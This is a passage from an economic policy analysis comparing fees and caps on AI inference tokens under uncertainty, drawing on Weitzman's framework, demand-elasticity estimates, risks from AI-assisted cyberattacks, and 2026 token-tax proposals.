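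A cliff of this kind can make the slope rule give the wrong answer. Suppose marginal harm follows the shallow line, but society suffers an extra $10 million of damage on any day when total inference passes 8 trillion tokens. The slope just below 8 trillion is still 0.25, which on its own gives Δ = +1.5 and favors a fee. A cap of 8 trillion avoids the extra damage. A fee is certain to avoid it only at $6 or more, and a $6 fee cuts use to 4 trillion tokens when demand is low. On average, the $6 fee leaves society $1 million a day worse off than the cap, and the original $4 fee leaves it $3.5 million a day worse off.

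A nearly flat value line also favours the cap, because when b is small, a slight error in the fee produces a large error in quantity. If the harm line stays shallow but b is 0.1, and demand differs from the forecast by only 50 cents either way, use under the fee would be either 3 trillion or 13 trillion tokens a day, and Δ would be −1.9. If value instead falls very steeply, as it does when users need a fixed amount and little more, quantity barely moves under either instrument and Δ is close to zero. Weitzman thought other considerations should decide such cases.

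He concluded from these extremes that prices can be a disastrous choice far more often than quantities can. The formula supports him in one respect. For a given harm slope d, the fee's advantage is at most σ²/(8d), reached when b is twice d. With the shallow harm line and σ² of 4, that maximum is $2 million a day. But Δ can fall without limit as b approaches zero. A planner who does not know the slopes therefore has some reason to prefer a cap as insurance.

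This argument deserves somewhat less weight because the extremes lie outside the range where the formula is reliable. Use cannot fall below zero, and no real value line stays flat forever. A cap can also do badly when the slopes are ordinary. If demand doubles because someone finds a valuable new use for inference, a cap that keeps the new use out may cause a large loss, and Δ grows with the square of that surprise whenever b exceeds d.

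### Many firms, with and without trading

So far, all users have been treated as a single user. When many firms use inference and their demand varies independently, a fee has another advantage, because tokens go automatically to the firms that turn out to value them most. Fixed quotas leave one firm short while another has more than it needs.

Suppose there are n similar firms, each with a forecasting error of variance σ², and let ρ be the correlation between any two firms' errors. Weitzman's result for the advantage of a fee over fixed quotas then becomes

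Δ = σ²[b − d(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)]/(2b²).

If the errors always move together, ρ is 1 and the original formula applies. With the steep harm line, the fee then does $2 million a day worse. If ten firms have independent errors, the fee does $1.6 million better than ten fixed quotas.

Much of this advantage comes from comparing the fee with quotas that firms can't trade. If firms can trade them, the tokens go to the highest bidders under a cap too. Weitzman acknowledged in a footnote that a total limit divided up by a market would do better than separate quotas, but regulators would still have to choose between a price and a quantity for the total. In the ten-firm example, tradable permits beat the fee by $0.2 million a day. The cap does better because the harm line is steep, but the margin is small because the ten independent errors largely cancel out in the total.

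Williams shows that tradable permits always beat fixed quotas if the regulated goods are perfect substitutes, which for inference means that harm depends only on the total number of tokens and not on who uses them. He also shows that if the harm from one kind of use does not depend on the amount of another, at least one of the alternatives, a fee or separate fixed quotas, does at least as well as tradable permits. A single permit market covering both network testing and biological research could fail for this reason. A surge in demand for network testing would draw permits away from biologists, but cutting the biologists' use would not make the extra network-testing tokens any safer.

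### Regulators who cannot assign probabilities

To use the formula, a regulator has to put a number on σ² and know the slopes. Weitzman considered a mild form of ignorance about the slope b, in which the regulator knows how strongly users respond to price on average but not how strongly they will respond this time. If δ² is the variance of that response relative to its average, the advantage of the fee becomes

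Δ = σ²[b − d(1 + δ²)]/(2b²).

Suppose a $1 change in price changes use by either 0.5 or 1.5 trillion tokens a day, with equal probability, so that δ² is 0.25. Δ then falls from +1.5 to about +1.4 for the shallow harm line and from −2 to −3 for the steep harm line.

Hill (2024), in *Prices vs Quantities under Severe Uncertainty*, studies a regulator who cannot justify any single probability distribution. The regulator considers a set of distributions and judges each policy by its worst expected cost across the set. If the set has only one member, this reduces to Weitzman's comparison. If the regulator knows only a range of possible cost curves, with no probabilities, the best permit policy is never worse than the best tax. It is strictly better when nothing specific is known about the slope of marginal cost, the counterpart of b. A regulator who sets a tax has to guard against both a weak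 response, which leaves too much harm, and a strong one, which destroys too much value. A cap removes that risk because the quantity is known in advance.

Hill argues that climate policy is in roughly this position, because the latest report of the UN's climate panel says only that marginal cost rises and gives no firm bounds on the slope. Whether inference is in the same position depends on how well anyone can estimate demand's response to price.

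A regulator may also not know who causes the harm. Kang (2026), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, studies a regulator who knows how much different people want to consume and the average harm per unit across people, but not whether the heavy users are the harmful ones. The regulator can choose any pricing schedule, including charges that rise or fall with use, and wants the best result in the worst case. The best policy by that standard is to cap each person's quantity and charge nothing below the cap.

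Suppose, for example, that 90 accounts each use 1 million tokens a day and ten each use 100 million. Averaged over accounts, the harm is 10 cents per million tokens. If every account is equally harmful per token, the total is $109 a day. If instead the ten heavy accounts do $1 of harm per million tokens and the others do none, the average is the same but the total is $1,000. In this worst case, all the harm comes from the heaviest users, so a cap on them reduces it, while a fee on the other 90 would discourage useful work without reducing harm.

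If the regulator has good evidence that people with stronger demand tend to do less harm per unit, the best worst-case policy is instead a uniform tax equal to the average harm. The regulator can set this tax without any information about demand. For inference, the choice therefore depends on whether a heavy user is more likely to be a software company or an attacker.

Kang also applies the method to the problem Weitzman posed, assuming that marginal harm does not change with quantity. The slope rule would then favour a fee, with an advantage of σ²/(2b), or $2 million a day in the running example. Kang's regulator, who does not know how harm and demand move together, still chooses a quantity. In the worst case, harm is greatest in the periods when use under a fee would be highest, which is the most extreme form of the covariance problem.

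Both results depend heavily on the worst-case standard. A regulator who judges policies by the most damaging pattern the evidence permits will value certainty about quantity very highly. Kang says the result describes what a regulator would choose when information is scarce and the aim is a worst-case guarantee. A regulator with even rough evidence that harm and demand are unrelated would give up useful AI inference by planning as if they were related.

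### What the formula assumes

**Straight lines near the best quantity.** The formula is exact if both curves are straight over the whole range in which use may vary. Otherwise it is an approximation for small errors, and the cliff at 8 trillion tokens shows how it can fail. The formula also assumes that surprises move the value line up or down without changing its slope. Adar and Griffin analyzed a case where uncertainty instead multiplies the cost of control, so errors grow with costs. The choice between a fee and a cap then depends on the whole probability distribution as well as the slopes.

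**Rising marginal harm.** Weitzman assumed that each additional unit does more harm than the last, which makes d positive. If marginal harm falls as use grows, d is negative, and the fee's advantage grows until marginal harm falls faster than marginal value. Beyond that point, the quantity at which the two lines cross is the worst choice available, and the regulator should consider only banning inference or leaving it unrestricted. Success rates that rise with the logarithm of the budget make falling marginal harm a real possibility, at least for a single attacker.

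This section compares a single fee with a single cap, each fixed for a period. A schedule that combines the two can beat either one alone. If the regulator could revise the fee or cap continually and users responded at once, the difference between them would disappear. In his later paper, Weitzman has in mind a regulatory cycle of perhaps five to ten years, which is a long time for inference, given how quickly its cost is falling.

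The same paper tests whether it helps to let firms save unused permits for later or borrow from future allowances. A company could save spare tokens in a quiet month and use them in a busy one. In a two-period model, either a plain fee or a plain cap always does better than a cap with saving and borrowing. These options make the cap behave partly like a fee, so when flexibility is valuable, a fee provides more of it.

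Pizer and Prest (2016), in *Prices versus Quantities with Policy Updating*, get the opposite result by letting the government revise the cap between periods. Firms that can hold permits over time will pay today whatever they expect permits to cost after the next revision. If they expect the government to correct its mistakes, today's price already reflects the correction, and permits can reach the ideal outcome in every period, which a fixed fee cannot do. Pizer and Prest estimate the advantage of such permits for climate policy at $2 billion over five years. That advantage can disappear if political pressure drives the revisions, because today's price then reflects the expected politics too.

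The derivation assumes full compliance, meaning that everyone pays the fee or holds a permit. Montero (1999), in *Prices vs. quantities with incomplete enforcement*, drops that assumption and finds that, when the curves are uncertain, weak enforcement favours caps. A cap is then better even when the slopes are equal and the original formula gives a tie. A likely reason is that more users break the rules when demand is high and permits are expensive, so actual use under a cap rises somewhat with demand, as it would under a fee.

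Measurement can also matter, because a regulator charging a fee must know how much each user consumed, while one enforcing a limit may only need to check whether the user stayed below it. Weitzman's example was an open-pit mine, where it is close to impossible to record how much pollution seeps into the ground but fairly easy to check that the owner has installed the required equipment.

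## Which way does the evidence on inference point?

To choose between a fee and a cap, a regulator needs to estimate how steeply the value of inference falls as use grows, how steeply marginal harm rises, and whether value and harm tend to move together. Economists have begun to measure the first, but estimates of the other two still depend mostly on reasoning about how each kind of harm occurs.

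### How strongly users respond to price

Much of the public data comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to hundreds of models through one interface. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) used its data in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* to estimate the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use falls when the price rises by 1%. Comparing different models gives a misleadingly low figure of 0.55, because better models cost more and attract more users. The researchers therefore compared companies that host the same open-weight model at different prices, and found that a 1% higher price goes with 1.11% fewer tokens.

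That figure describes one host of one model. A host that raises its price loses customers to rivals selling the same model, but a government fee would raise every host's price at once. Demirer and colleagues say the elasticity of the whole market is substantially smaller, though they do not estimate it. Part of the response they measured may come from OpenRouter's software, which can automatically route requests to cheaper hosts. The estimate leaves out closed models because sellers of the same closed model charge almost identical prices.

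Lisk (2026), in *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, grouped models into broader products, such as all of one company's flagship models, and found an average elasticity of 0.78. The estimate rises to 1.10 if Lisk assumes less demand outside OpenRouter.

Both studies measure short-run responses. A firm that has built its product around a model will not rebuild it because of one week's prices, but several years of cheap inference can bring in new users. Demirer and colleagues leave open the possibility that long-run demand responds much more to price. For the whole market, an elasticity of 0.5 is a reasonable guess over a few months, but it could exceed 1 over several years.

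### From elasticity to slope

The formula for the price advantage needs b, the slope of the value line. If P is the price users pay, Q is total use and ε is the elasticity, then

b = P/(εQ).

In the last week of Lisk's data, in February 2026, OpenRouter handled 9.89 trillion tokens, or about 1.4 trillion a day. At a price of roughly $1 per million tokens, b is about 1.4 if the elasticity is 0.5 and about 0.6 if it is 1.11.

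OpenRouter is only a small part of the market, and b would be smaller in a larger one. It is easier to compare value and harm in percentages. Let e be the percentage by which marginal harm rises when total use rises by 1%, and let t be the corrective fee, which equals marginal harm at the best level of use. The slope of marginal harm is then et/Q, and the fee does better than the cap if

e < P/(εt).

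The table gives this limit for a fee of 50 cents per million tokens. P includes the fee.

| Provider's price per million tokens | Price with the fee | Limit on e if ε is 0.5 | Limit on e if ε is 1.11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5.00 | $5.50 | 22 | 9.9 |
| $0.50 | $1.00 | 4 | 1.8 |

With a $5 price and an elasticity of 0.5, marginal harm would have to rise by more than 22% for each 1% increase in total use before the slopes favoured a cap. So when a token's harm is small compared with its price, only a very steep harm curve justifies a cap. This threshold falls as inference gets cheaper and as users become more responsive to price, so both trends weaken the case for a fee over time.

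Since the marginal private value is what users gain minus the cost of supplying them, b also includes the rate at which supply costs rise. If chips are already busy and new ones take a year to arrive, serving more users quickly becomes expensive. Demirer and colleagues found that hosts tended to run more slowly on days when they handled more tokens, a faint sign of limited capacity, but the effect was not statistically significant.

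In the running example, where b is 1 and σ² is 4, suppose scarce chips raise b to 4. With the shallow harm line, the fee's advantage shrinks from $1.5 million a day to about $0.5 million. With the steep line, the fee goes from a $2 million disadvantage to a $0.25 million advantage. The fee is therefore better with either line when chips are scarce, but the choice matters less because total use can hardly change under either instrument. If supply were completely fixed, a modest fee would reduce the providers' profits and leave total use the same.

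### How fixed fees and caps drift

Epoch AI found that the inference price of reaching a given score on each of six benchmarks fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. For example, the price of matching the original GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell from $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 to $0.12 in December 2024. The data end in early 2025, and Epoch AI cautions that the fastest falls were recent and may not last.

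Ruiloba Portilla's estimate of a 73-fold yearly fall for a composite index is a median across several score levels. An average that gives more weight to the more precise estimates is 27-fold, after leaving out one level distorted by an early and very expensive reasoning model. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites lower figures for two mathematics benchmarks, 24.5-fold and 3.23-fold a year. A tenfold fall takes about two years at the slowest of these rates and about six months at the fastest.

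The price of a given capability can fall because each token costs less or because the job takes fewer tokens. A fixed fee per token has a different effect in each case. Suppose the fee is 50 cents per million tokens, and a job initially takes 10 million tokens at $5 per million.

| Change | Tokens needed | Provider's charge | Fee | Fee as a share of the charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 million | $50 | $5 | 10% |
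| Tokens cost a tenth as much | 10 million | $5 | $5 | 100% |
| The job needs a tenth of the tokens | 1 million | $5 | $0.50 | 10% |

Cheap models have mostly followed the second row. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that token prices halve every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones. A 50-cent fee that began as a minor charge would eventually make up most of the cost of simple work such as translation, even if that work became no more harmful.

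The most capable models are closer to the third row. Du found almost no steady decline in flagship token prices, and Demirer and colleagues note that Anthropic charged the same for Claude 4 Sonnet as for its predecessor. The savings on these models come from needing fewer tokens. One OpenAI model used 43 million tokens in April 2025 to score 27% on a set of university-level mathematics problems, and eight months later a newer one used 5 million for the same score, according to an Epoch AI comparison relayed in gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026).

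That change would loosen a fixed cap as well as a fixed fee. A cap of 6 trillion tokens a day would allow about 140,000 daily runs of that test with the older model and 1.2 million with the newer one. The regulator would have to cut the cap to 0.7 trillion to keep the number of runs constant, or raise the 50-cent fee to $4.30 to keep the charge per run constant.

The fee loosens further because it lets the number of tokens grow too. OpenRouter's weekly total tripled over the 27 weeks that Lisk studied. Under a cap, similar growth in demand would raise the permit price instead. An outdated cap is therefore safer than an outdated fee, but it would exclude a growing amount of useful work. A given capability may also become less dangerous as defenders adopt better models, so a regulator should not automatically tighten the fee or the cap at the full rate of technical progress.

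### Diffuse harm from total use

Some harms, plausibly including spam and fake product reviews, depend mainly on total inference use. If users generate 10% more tokens for the same mix of purposes, they probably produce about 10% more spam. Each message would still do about as much harm as before, so marginal harm would be flat.

Marginal harm could rise if the extra volume overwhelmed the people who review complaints, or fall if readers learned to distrust everything. But even if total harm grew with the square of total use, marginal harm would rise by only 1% for each 1% increase in use. That is below every limit in the table on slopes, so a fee would do better than a cap.

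A fee's advantage over a cap may be large because demand is hard to predict. Suppose marginal harm is constant, the price elasticity of demand is 0.5, and demand is 50% higher than forecast. A fee equal to marginal harm would allow the extra use, while a cap set at the forecast would prevent it, causing a loss equal to about 25% of forecast spending on inference, including the fee.

### A few very large runs

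The relevant quantity for a major cyberattack is the run's token budget. Success rises with the logarithm of that budget, so each extra token adds less than the one before. Marginal harm within a run therefore falls, at least on average across many targets.

In the earlier example, a model succeeded 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. On the curve joining those points, the next million tokens adds 0.078/B to the chance of success, where B is the budget in millions of tokens. If a successful attack costs others $1 million, the marginal harm per million tokens is about $39,000 at a budget of 2 million and $1,600 at 50 million.

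This upsets the usual search for the quantity at which marginal value equals marginal harm. Let G be the attacker's gain from success, L the loss to everyone else, and c the cost of supplying a million tokens. The net value to society of the next million tokens is

0.078(G − L)/B − c.

If L is greater than G, this is negative at every budget. An attacker who gains $200,000 by causing $1 million of damage makes society worse off with every token, so the best budget is zero. The slopes, b = 0.078G/B² and d = −0.078L/B², lead to the same conclusion, since marginal harm falls faster than marginal value whenever L exceeds G. Weitzman's formula compares small adjustments around a best quantity, and here no quantity above zero is best.

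A legitimate security tester has a large G and a small L, and should get a substantial budget. If the regulator can tell testers from attackers, the best policy is to admit testers and exclude attackers. If it cannot, the decision depends on the average user. Suppose every success is worth $20,000 to the user and does $1 million of damage when the user is an attacker. Ignoring the cost of tokens, the service does more good than harm only if attackers make up less than 2% of users. A small change in that share can therefore change the best policy from allowing large runs to banning them.

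Marginal harm can follow a different pattern for a single target than for the average. For a target like The Last Ones, the simulated company network that took at least 30 million tokens to complete, marginal harm is close to zero at first, rises steeply near the required budget, and then falls. The best limit is again likely to be at one extreme, either just below the steep rise or high enough not to restrict useful runs. Tightening a limit from 90 million to 80 million tokens would reduce useful work without preventing much harm.

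Marginal harm can fall within each run and still be flat across the market. If total use grows because existing attackers use more tokens per run, each extra token does less harm than the last, but if it grows because more attackers arrive with the same token budgets, harm grows in proportion to the number of attackers. A regulator who sees only total tokens cannot tell which is happening.

### Discoveries that cannot be withdrawn

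An attack ends, but a published method for making a weapon remains available. Climate economists have studied a similar problem because carbon dioxide stays in the air long after a factory emits it. Newell and Pizer (1998), in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty*, extended Weitzman's analysis to harm that depends on an accumulated stock. In the notation used for inference, their result is

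Δ = σ²(b − dMC)/(2b²).

M accounts for persistence and C for surprises in demand that last from one year to the next. If r is the yearly discount rate and w is the share of the stock that disappears each year, then

M = (1 + r)/[(1 + r) − (1 − w)²],

provided the slope of the harm curve does not itself change over time. The share that remains after a year appears squared because the expected loss depends on the square of the error in the stock.

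Both M and C favour the cap. With a 5% discount rate, M is 21 if none of the stock ever disappears and 1.3 if half of it disappears each year, as might happen with software flaws that vendors steadily repair. C is 1 if each year's surprise in demand is independent of the last, and higher if surprises persist, because the errors then add up instead of cancelling. The popularity of a useful new model probably persists.

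Newell and Pizer nevertheless found that a carbon tax would produce nearly five times the expected benefit of permits, because one year's emissions add little to the stock. The harm curve would have to be 7,300 times steeper than they estimated for the two instruments to have equal expected benefits over a single year, and 360 times steeper for a 40-year policy.

This reasoning carries over poorly to AI. Newell and Pizer found a general preference for prices when the best policy cuts emissions by less than about 40%, except when the stock is smaller than 20 years' worth of the current flow or when benefits and costs diverge by more than 10% a year. Both exceptions could apply to inference. If all use grew as fast as OpenRouter's did in Lisk's data, about 90% of all tokens ever generated would come from the latest year. If dangerous discoveries grew roughly in line with tokens, the stock would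 be little more than one year's flow. Costs are also changing far faster than 10% a year. A fee may still be better, but that no longer follows from the size of the stock.

The model also assumes that marginal harm does not fall as the stock grows. This assumption fits a collection of software flaws if each one gives attackers another way in, and it fits even better if attackers can combine them. It does not fit a single discovery that does most of its damage when it first becomes public.

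Suppose every trillion tokens has a one in 10,000 chance of producing such a discovery. After 10,000 trillion tokens, there is a 63% chance that the discovery is already public, so the next token's expected harm is only 37% of the first token's. At 6 trillion tokens a day, the average wait for the discovery is 4.6 years. A cap of 3 trillion a day would extend it to 9.1 years. The value of that delay depends on what defenders do with it. If they can do nothing useful, the choice is again close to all or nothing, between preventing the kind of work that leads to the discovery and accepting that someone will eventually make it.

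### AI research that speeds up AI

When a laboratory uses models to build better models, the gains can compound. Suppose capability grows by 5% a month and each extra unit of research inference adds one percentage point to that rate. After two years, capability is 3.2 times its starting level at 5% a month, 4.0 times at 6%, 5.1 times at 7% and 6.3 times at 8%. Each extra unit adds about a quarter more capability than the one before. If harm rises in line with capability, marginal harm rises steeply with research inference.

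Diminishing returns to inference counteract this. Suppose instead that each doubling of research inference adds one percentage point to monthly growth. Marginal harm then falls as inference increases if the regulator looks less than about 69 months ahead, and rises over longer horizons. If each doubling adds three points, the turning point is 23 months. A regulator would therefore need to know how much faster research goes with extra inference, which is much harder to measure than success on a hacking test.

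The strongest argument for a cap is that there may be a threshold, such as a rate of progress beyond which people can no longer check what the systems are doing. Newell and Pizer note that a distant threshold matters less today, because later harm counts for less and some of the stock may disappear first. They suggest that a price may make sense now and a quantity limit later, but a nearby threshold would call for a quantity limit immediately. If progress is compounding, it may soon reach a threshold that looks distant.

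### Thresholds in unknown places

Pizer (2003), in *Climate Change Catastrophes*, tested how much a threshold strengthens the case for a cap, using a model of the world economy and climate with more than a thousand possible futures. When damage rose with the square of warming, the best carbon tax produced $138 billion in expected benefits and the best permit policy produced $20 billion. He then made damage rise with the twelfth power of warming, so that it was negligible below three degrees but destroyed the economy above four. Permits then did better by more than $600 billion, but this was a difference of less than 2%, because both policies produced over $34 trillion in benefits. Permits did not improve on the best tax by more than 10% in any of his cases.

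One reason is that any policy strong enough to prevent the catastrophe provides most of the benefit. To prevent it, the tax had to start at $35 per ton of carbon instead of $8 and pass $500 by 2060. The other reason is that permits limit emissions, while the catastrophe depends on temperature. Since the link between emissions and temperature is uncertain, the government has to set the limit low enough to be safe if the climate proves unusually sensitive.

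The link between tokens and dangerous capability is even weaker, because a token from one model can accomplish far more than a token from another. A cap on tokens would have to account for that difference, and would sometimes prevent a lot of harmless use. Pizer's 10% is less likely to apply to AI. The figure depends on polluters responding to a very high tax by cutting emissions, but a laboratory racing its rivals to build a more powerful system might pay the tax instead.

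Pizer also shows that the choice between a fee and a cap depends on how well the regulator knows where the threshold is. In the earlier example, going over a cliff at 8 trillion tokens a day caused $10 million of extra damage, and a cap was clearly better. Suppose instead that the cliff is equally likely to be anywhere between 4 and 12 trillion. Each extra trillion tokens in that range has a one in eight chance of crossing it, which adds $1.25 to the expected harm of every million tokens. The harm line moves up but gets no steeper, so the fee is again better by $1.5 million a day. If the regulator could narrow the range to between 7.5 and 8.5 trillion, a cap just below it would again be better. Research that locates a threshold can therefore change which instrument is best, as well as how strict it should be.

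### Do usefulness and danger rise together?

A positive correlation between value and harm favours the cap. The main reason to expect one is that the same coding skills are useful to both programmers and attackers. Demirer and colleagues found that programmers use more capable models than any other group of customers they studied, so improvements in models' coding ability probably account for some of the unexpected changes in demand.

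Their evidence on new releases points the other way. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best models for coding, its use grew almost exactly as fast as use of the previous version fell. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was cheap and fast but less capable, and its release seems to have expanded the market. These comparisons cover only 20 days on either side of each release and cannot rule out other causes. If the pattern is general, total use jumps when weaker models get cheaper, while a more capable model can increase danger with little change in the number of tokens. A better model may even need fewer tokens for each job, which would make the correlation negative.

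The size of the correlation matters as well as its sign. When marginal harm is flat, the cap does better than the fee only if the dollar change in harm is more than half the dollar change in private value. Suppose a new model raises both what users will pay for a million tokens and the harm those tokens do by the same percentage. With a provider's price of $5 and marginal harm of 50 cents, the dollar change in harm is only 9% of the change in value, so the fee does better. With a provider's price of 50 cents, it is exactly half, and the fee and cap tie. The correlation therefore matters more as inference gets cheaper.

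Karp and Traeger identify a reason for a positive correlation when harm accumulates, and it does not depend on shared skills. Suppose an invention makes inference more valuable for years. People will use more of it, and the future stock of dangerous discoveries will be larger. If additions to a large stock do more harm than additions to a small one, a discovery made today also becomes more harmful, because it will be part of that larger stock. The mechanism would not apply to spam, which leaves no lasting stock.

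Slow adoption strengthens the effect because an invention then raises future use more than current use. For carbon, Karp and Traeger estimate that firms adopt about 30% of an innovation within a five-year policy period. At that level of adoption, taxes and permits perform equally well under their baseline assumptions and a discount rate of 1.5%. With a rate of 0.5%, permits do better however quickly firms adopt. This is far less favourable to taxes than Newell and Pizer's result. Karp and Traeger say their estimates favour permits more than earlier ones did because firms adopt inventions gradually, the warming from past emissions does not fade, and the shocks in their model are lasting changes in technology. In *Prices versus Quantities Revisited*, Berreby, Wang and Wang (2021) likewise found that lasting shocks matter as much as the slopes in a model with two economies.

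Existing customers adopt new models quickly. None of the ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had been available ten months earlier. Firms that do not yet use AI may take much longer to start. If most future growth comes from them, this year's rise in demand will understate the eventual rise. That would favour a cap on the kinds of inference whose harm accumulates.

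## Could a fee on AI use deter dangerous use?

In 2026, politicians, investors and economists proposed new taxes on AI, several of which would charge for inference. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists options for American governments, from levies on data centres and chips to a tax on tokens. The aims stated in its summary are to raise revenue, make companies pay a fair share, make data centres bear the costs they impose on their neighbours, discourage layoffs and speculative investment, and check the power of large firms, but they do not include deterring cyberattacks or weapons research.

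### Who wants to tax inference, and why

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) make the most detailed academic proposal for a token tax in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*. They fear that automation will shrink wages, which governments tax for much of their revenue. Digital Today reports that the American investor Mark Cuban suggested a token tax in May 2026, mainly to make AI companies save energy. In August, Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced a bill that would tax AI companies and spend the money on public jobs. Others want a compute tax on chips, data centres or computing time. Albrecht (2026), in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, quotes the Nobel laureate Simon Johnson calling such a tax a sensible way to slow automation.

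| Proposal | What it taxes | Rate | Exemptions | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irwin and colleagues | Tokens sold to final users | A percentage of the bill (10% in their example) | Sales to other businesses; AI companies with low revenue | Replace lost taxes on wages |
| Cuban | Tokens from commercial providers | Under 50 cents per million | Open-source models; inference on personal devices | Save energy and raise revenue |
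| House bill | Value of tokens or revenue from AI services | 2% of token value or 3% of revenue, rising with unemployment | Some research and non-profit uses | Pay for public jobs |
| Compute tax | Chips, data centres or computing time | None agreed | None agreed | Slow automation or raise revenue |

Cuban expects the tax to raise about $10 billion a year at first. At 50 cents per million tokens, that would require taxing 55 trillion tokens a day, nearly 40 times the daily volume on the OpenRouter marketplace in February 2026.

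The House referred Casar's bill to two committees on 6 August, according to the official record, U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026). PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a legislation-tracking service's summary, lists a fourth sponsor by late August and no votes. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

A company would owe the larger of the bill's two taxes, 3% of its revenue or 2% of the value of its tokens. If it sold all its tokens at market value, it would always owe the 3%. The 2% tax would be larger only if the tokens were worth more than one and a half times the revenue, perhaps because the company used its own models heavily. Whether the tax covers that use matters because a tax on sales misses the inference that a laboratory uses to build better models. PRIA describes the tax base as tokens processed,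 which could include that inference. *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), a press release from the Office of Rep. Greg Casar, describes it as tokens sold.

In Brookings' *The future of tax policy*, the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood distinguish taxes on the consumption of AI services from taxes on the capital that produces them. They consider a token tax sound if final users pay it, because it works like a sales tax and leaves companies free to invest. Albrecht quotes them comparing a compute tax to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution".

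Most of the other plans also concern jobs or inequality. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Bill Gates wants to tax tokens and robots because the present system favours replacing people with machines. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a 3% tax on revenue from model use, with the proceeds redistributed. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) reports that Michigan state senator Mallory McMorrow proposes spending the revenue from a token tax on apprenticeships.

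A few researchers consider taxes as a remedy for harm. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) includes cybersecurity and catastrophic risks among the harms that AI may impose on others, but the taxes it works out in most detail concern lost jobs and the water and electricity that data centres use.

### Raising money or reducing use

Casar wants the tax both to slow job losses and to pay for new jobs. The more it slows job losses, the less money it will raise for new jobs. The same conflict would affect a fee meant to reduce danger.

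In the earlier example, marginal private value is 10 − q dollars per million tokens, so a fee of t dollars leaves use at 10 − t trillion tokens a day and raises t(10 − t) million dollars. Revenue peaks at $25 million a day, with a $5 fee. If every million tokens does $8 of harm, the corrective fee is $8, which cuts use to 2 trillion tokens a day and raises only $16 million. A government that relied on the revenue might prefer to keep the fee at $5. The treasury would gain $9 million a day compared with the $8 fee, but the extra 3 trillion tokens would do $4.5 million more harm than they were worth to their users.

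The rates in the House bill are far too low for this to be a problem yet. If companies passed the whole 3% on to customers and the price elasticity of demand were 0.5, use would fall by about 1.5%. Under the same assumptions, the 10% tax in Irwin and colleagues' example would reduce use by about 5%.

These taxes are also designed to suit their purpose. The House bill's rate rises with unemployment, so it would stay at its minimum during a wave of AI-assisted attacks in a year of full employment. Irwin and colleagues exempt sales to businesses to avoid discouraging investment, but an attacker can buy through a company, and laboratories' research is also a business use. Cuban's exemption for open-source models would apply to DeepSeek V4 Flash, which solved 86% of the hacking challenges in one of the tests described earlier.

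### The critics and the replies

Albrecht's main objection rests on a theorem by Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, which implies that governments should not tax goods that firms use to make other goods. They should let production run as efficiently as possible and then tax and redistribute what it yields. Drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection all use computing as an input, so a tax on it raises their costs. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, from ITIF, a technology policy institute in Washington, adds that such a tax would hold back productivity, which official forecasters expect to grow by only 1.4% a year until 2035.

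This is a good argument against taxing business use for revenue, but a much weaker one against a corrective fee. A fee equal to the harm makes production more efficient, whoever the buyer is. Albrecht accepts that principle but suspects the right correction could be a subsidy, because AI also benefits people who don't pay for it, as when one firm's experience may lower costs for others. If a million tokens did other people 50 cents of harm and 70 cents of good, the best uniform policy would be a 20-cent subsidy. Nobody has measured either figure, and Albrecht distrusts claims about both external harms and external benefits.

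ITIF also doubts that AI will shrink the tax base or cause mass unemployment. It calculates that tax revenue would decline only if labour's share of national income fell by 5 percentage points in a single year. That share has fallen by about 0.1% a year over the past 73 years. If ITIF is right, most current proposals lose their purpose, but the case for a fee on dangerous use is unaffected.

Any fee on AI use risks pushing AI activity abroad. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican who co-chairs the Senate's AI caucus, told Roll Call that taxing AI would slow it in America and send it elsewhere. Palmer Luckey, who founded the defence company Anduril, said that Cuban's tax would make foreign models more attractive. Irwin and colleagues reply that a token tax is charged according to where the customer is, so a provider gains nothing by moving its data centre. They concede that high taxes influence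 where innovative firms settle, and suggest exempting small companies, phasing the tax in and having groups of countries adopt it together. These measures might keep companies from leaving, but they would not stop an attacker from buying tokens in a country outside the group.

A fee on AI use also requires deciding what to count. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), the economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin asks how anyone would identify a single token. Casar answers that AI companies already count tokens to bill their largest customers. But the same sentence can be a different number of tokens in another model or language, so Irwin and colleagues want separate rates for different families of models.

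They also consider taxing floating-point operations instead. If a provider found a way to produce the same 1,000 tokens with half the computation, that tax would halve even though the output was worth as much as before. But taxing operations has an advantage for deterring dangerous use. A fixed fee per token is the same for a small, weak model as for a large, capable one. A model with ten times as many parameters needs roughly ten times as many operations per token, so a tax on operations would be roughly ten times as high.

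A percentage tax stays in proportion to token prices as they fall, which answers an objection to fixed fees listed in The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter. But this makes it worse than a fixed fee at deterring dangerous use. If the price of the compute for an attack falls from $10 to $1, a 10% tax falls from $1 to 10 cents, though the attack does as much damage as before.

### How high would the fee have to be?

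The UK AI Security Institute's hacking runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average. A fee of 50 cents per million tokens would add $25 to a run that used all 50 million, bringing the total to about $35. That is more than three times the original cost, but still very little to someone who hopes to extort thousands of dollars.

Raising the cost of that run to $100,000 would take a fee of about $2,000 per million tokens. Everyone else would pay the fee too. A single answer of 1,000 tokens would cost an extra $2, and a programmer whose coding agent used 5 million tokens in a day would owe $10,000.

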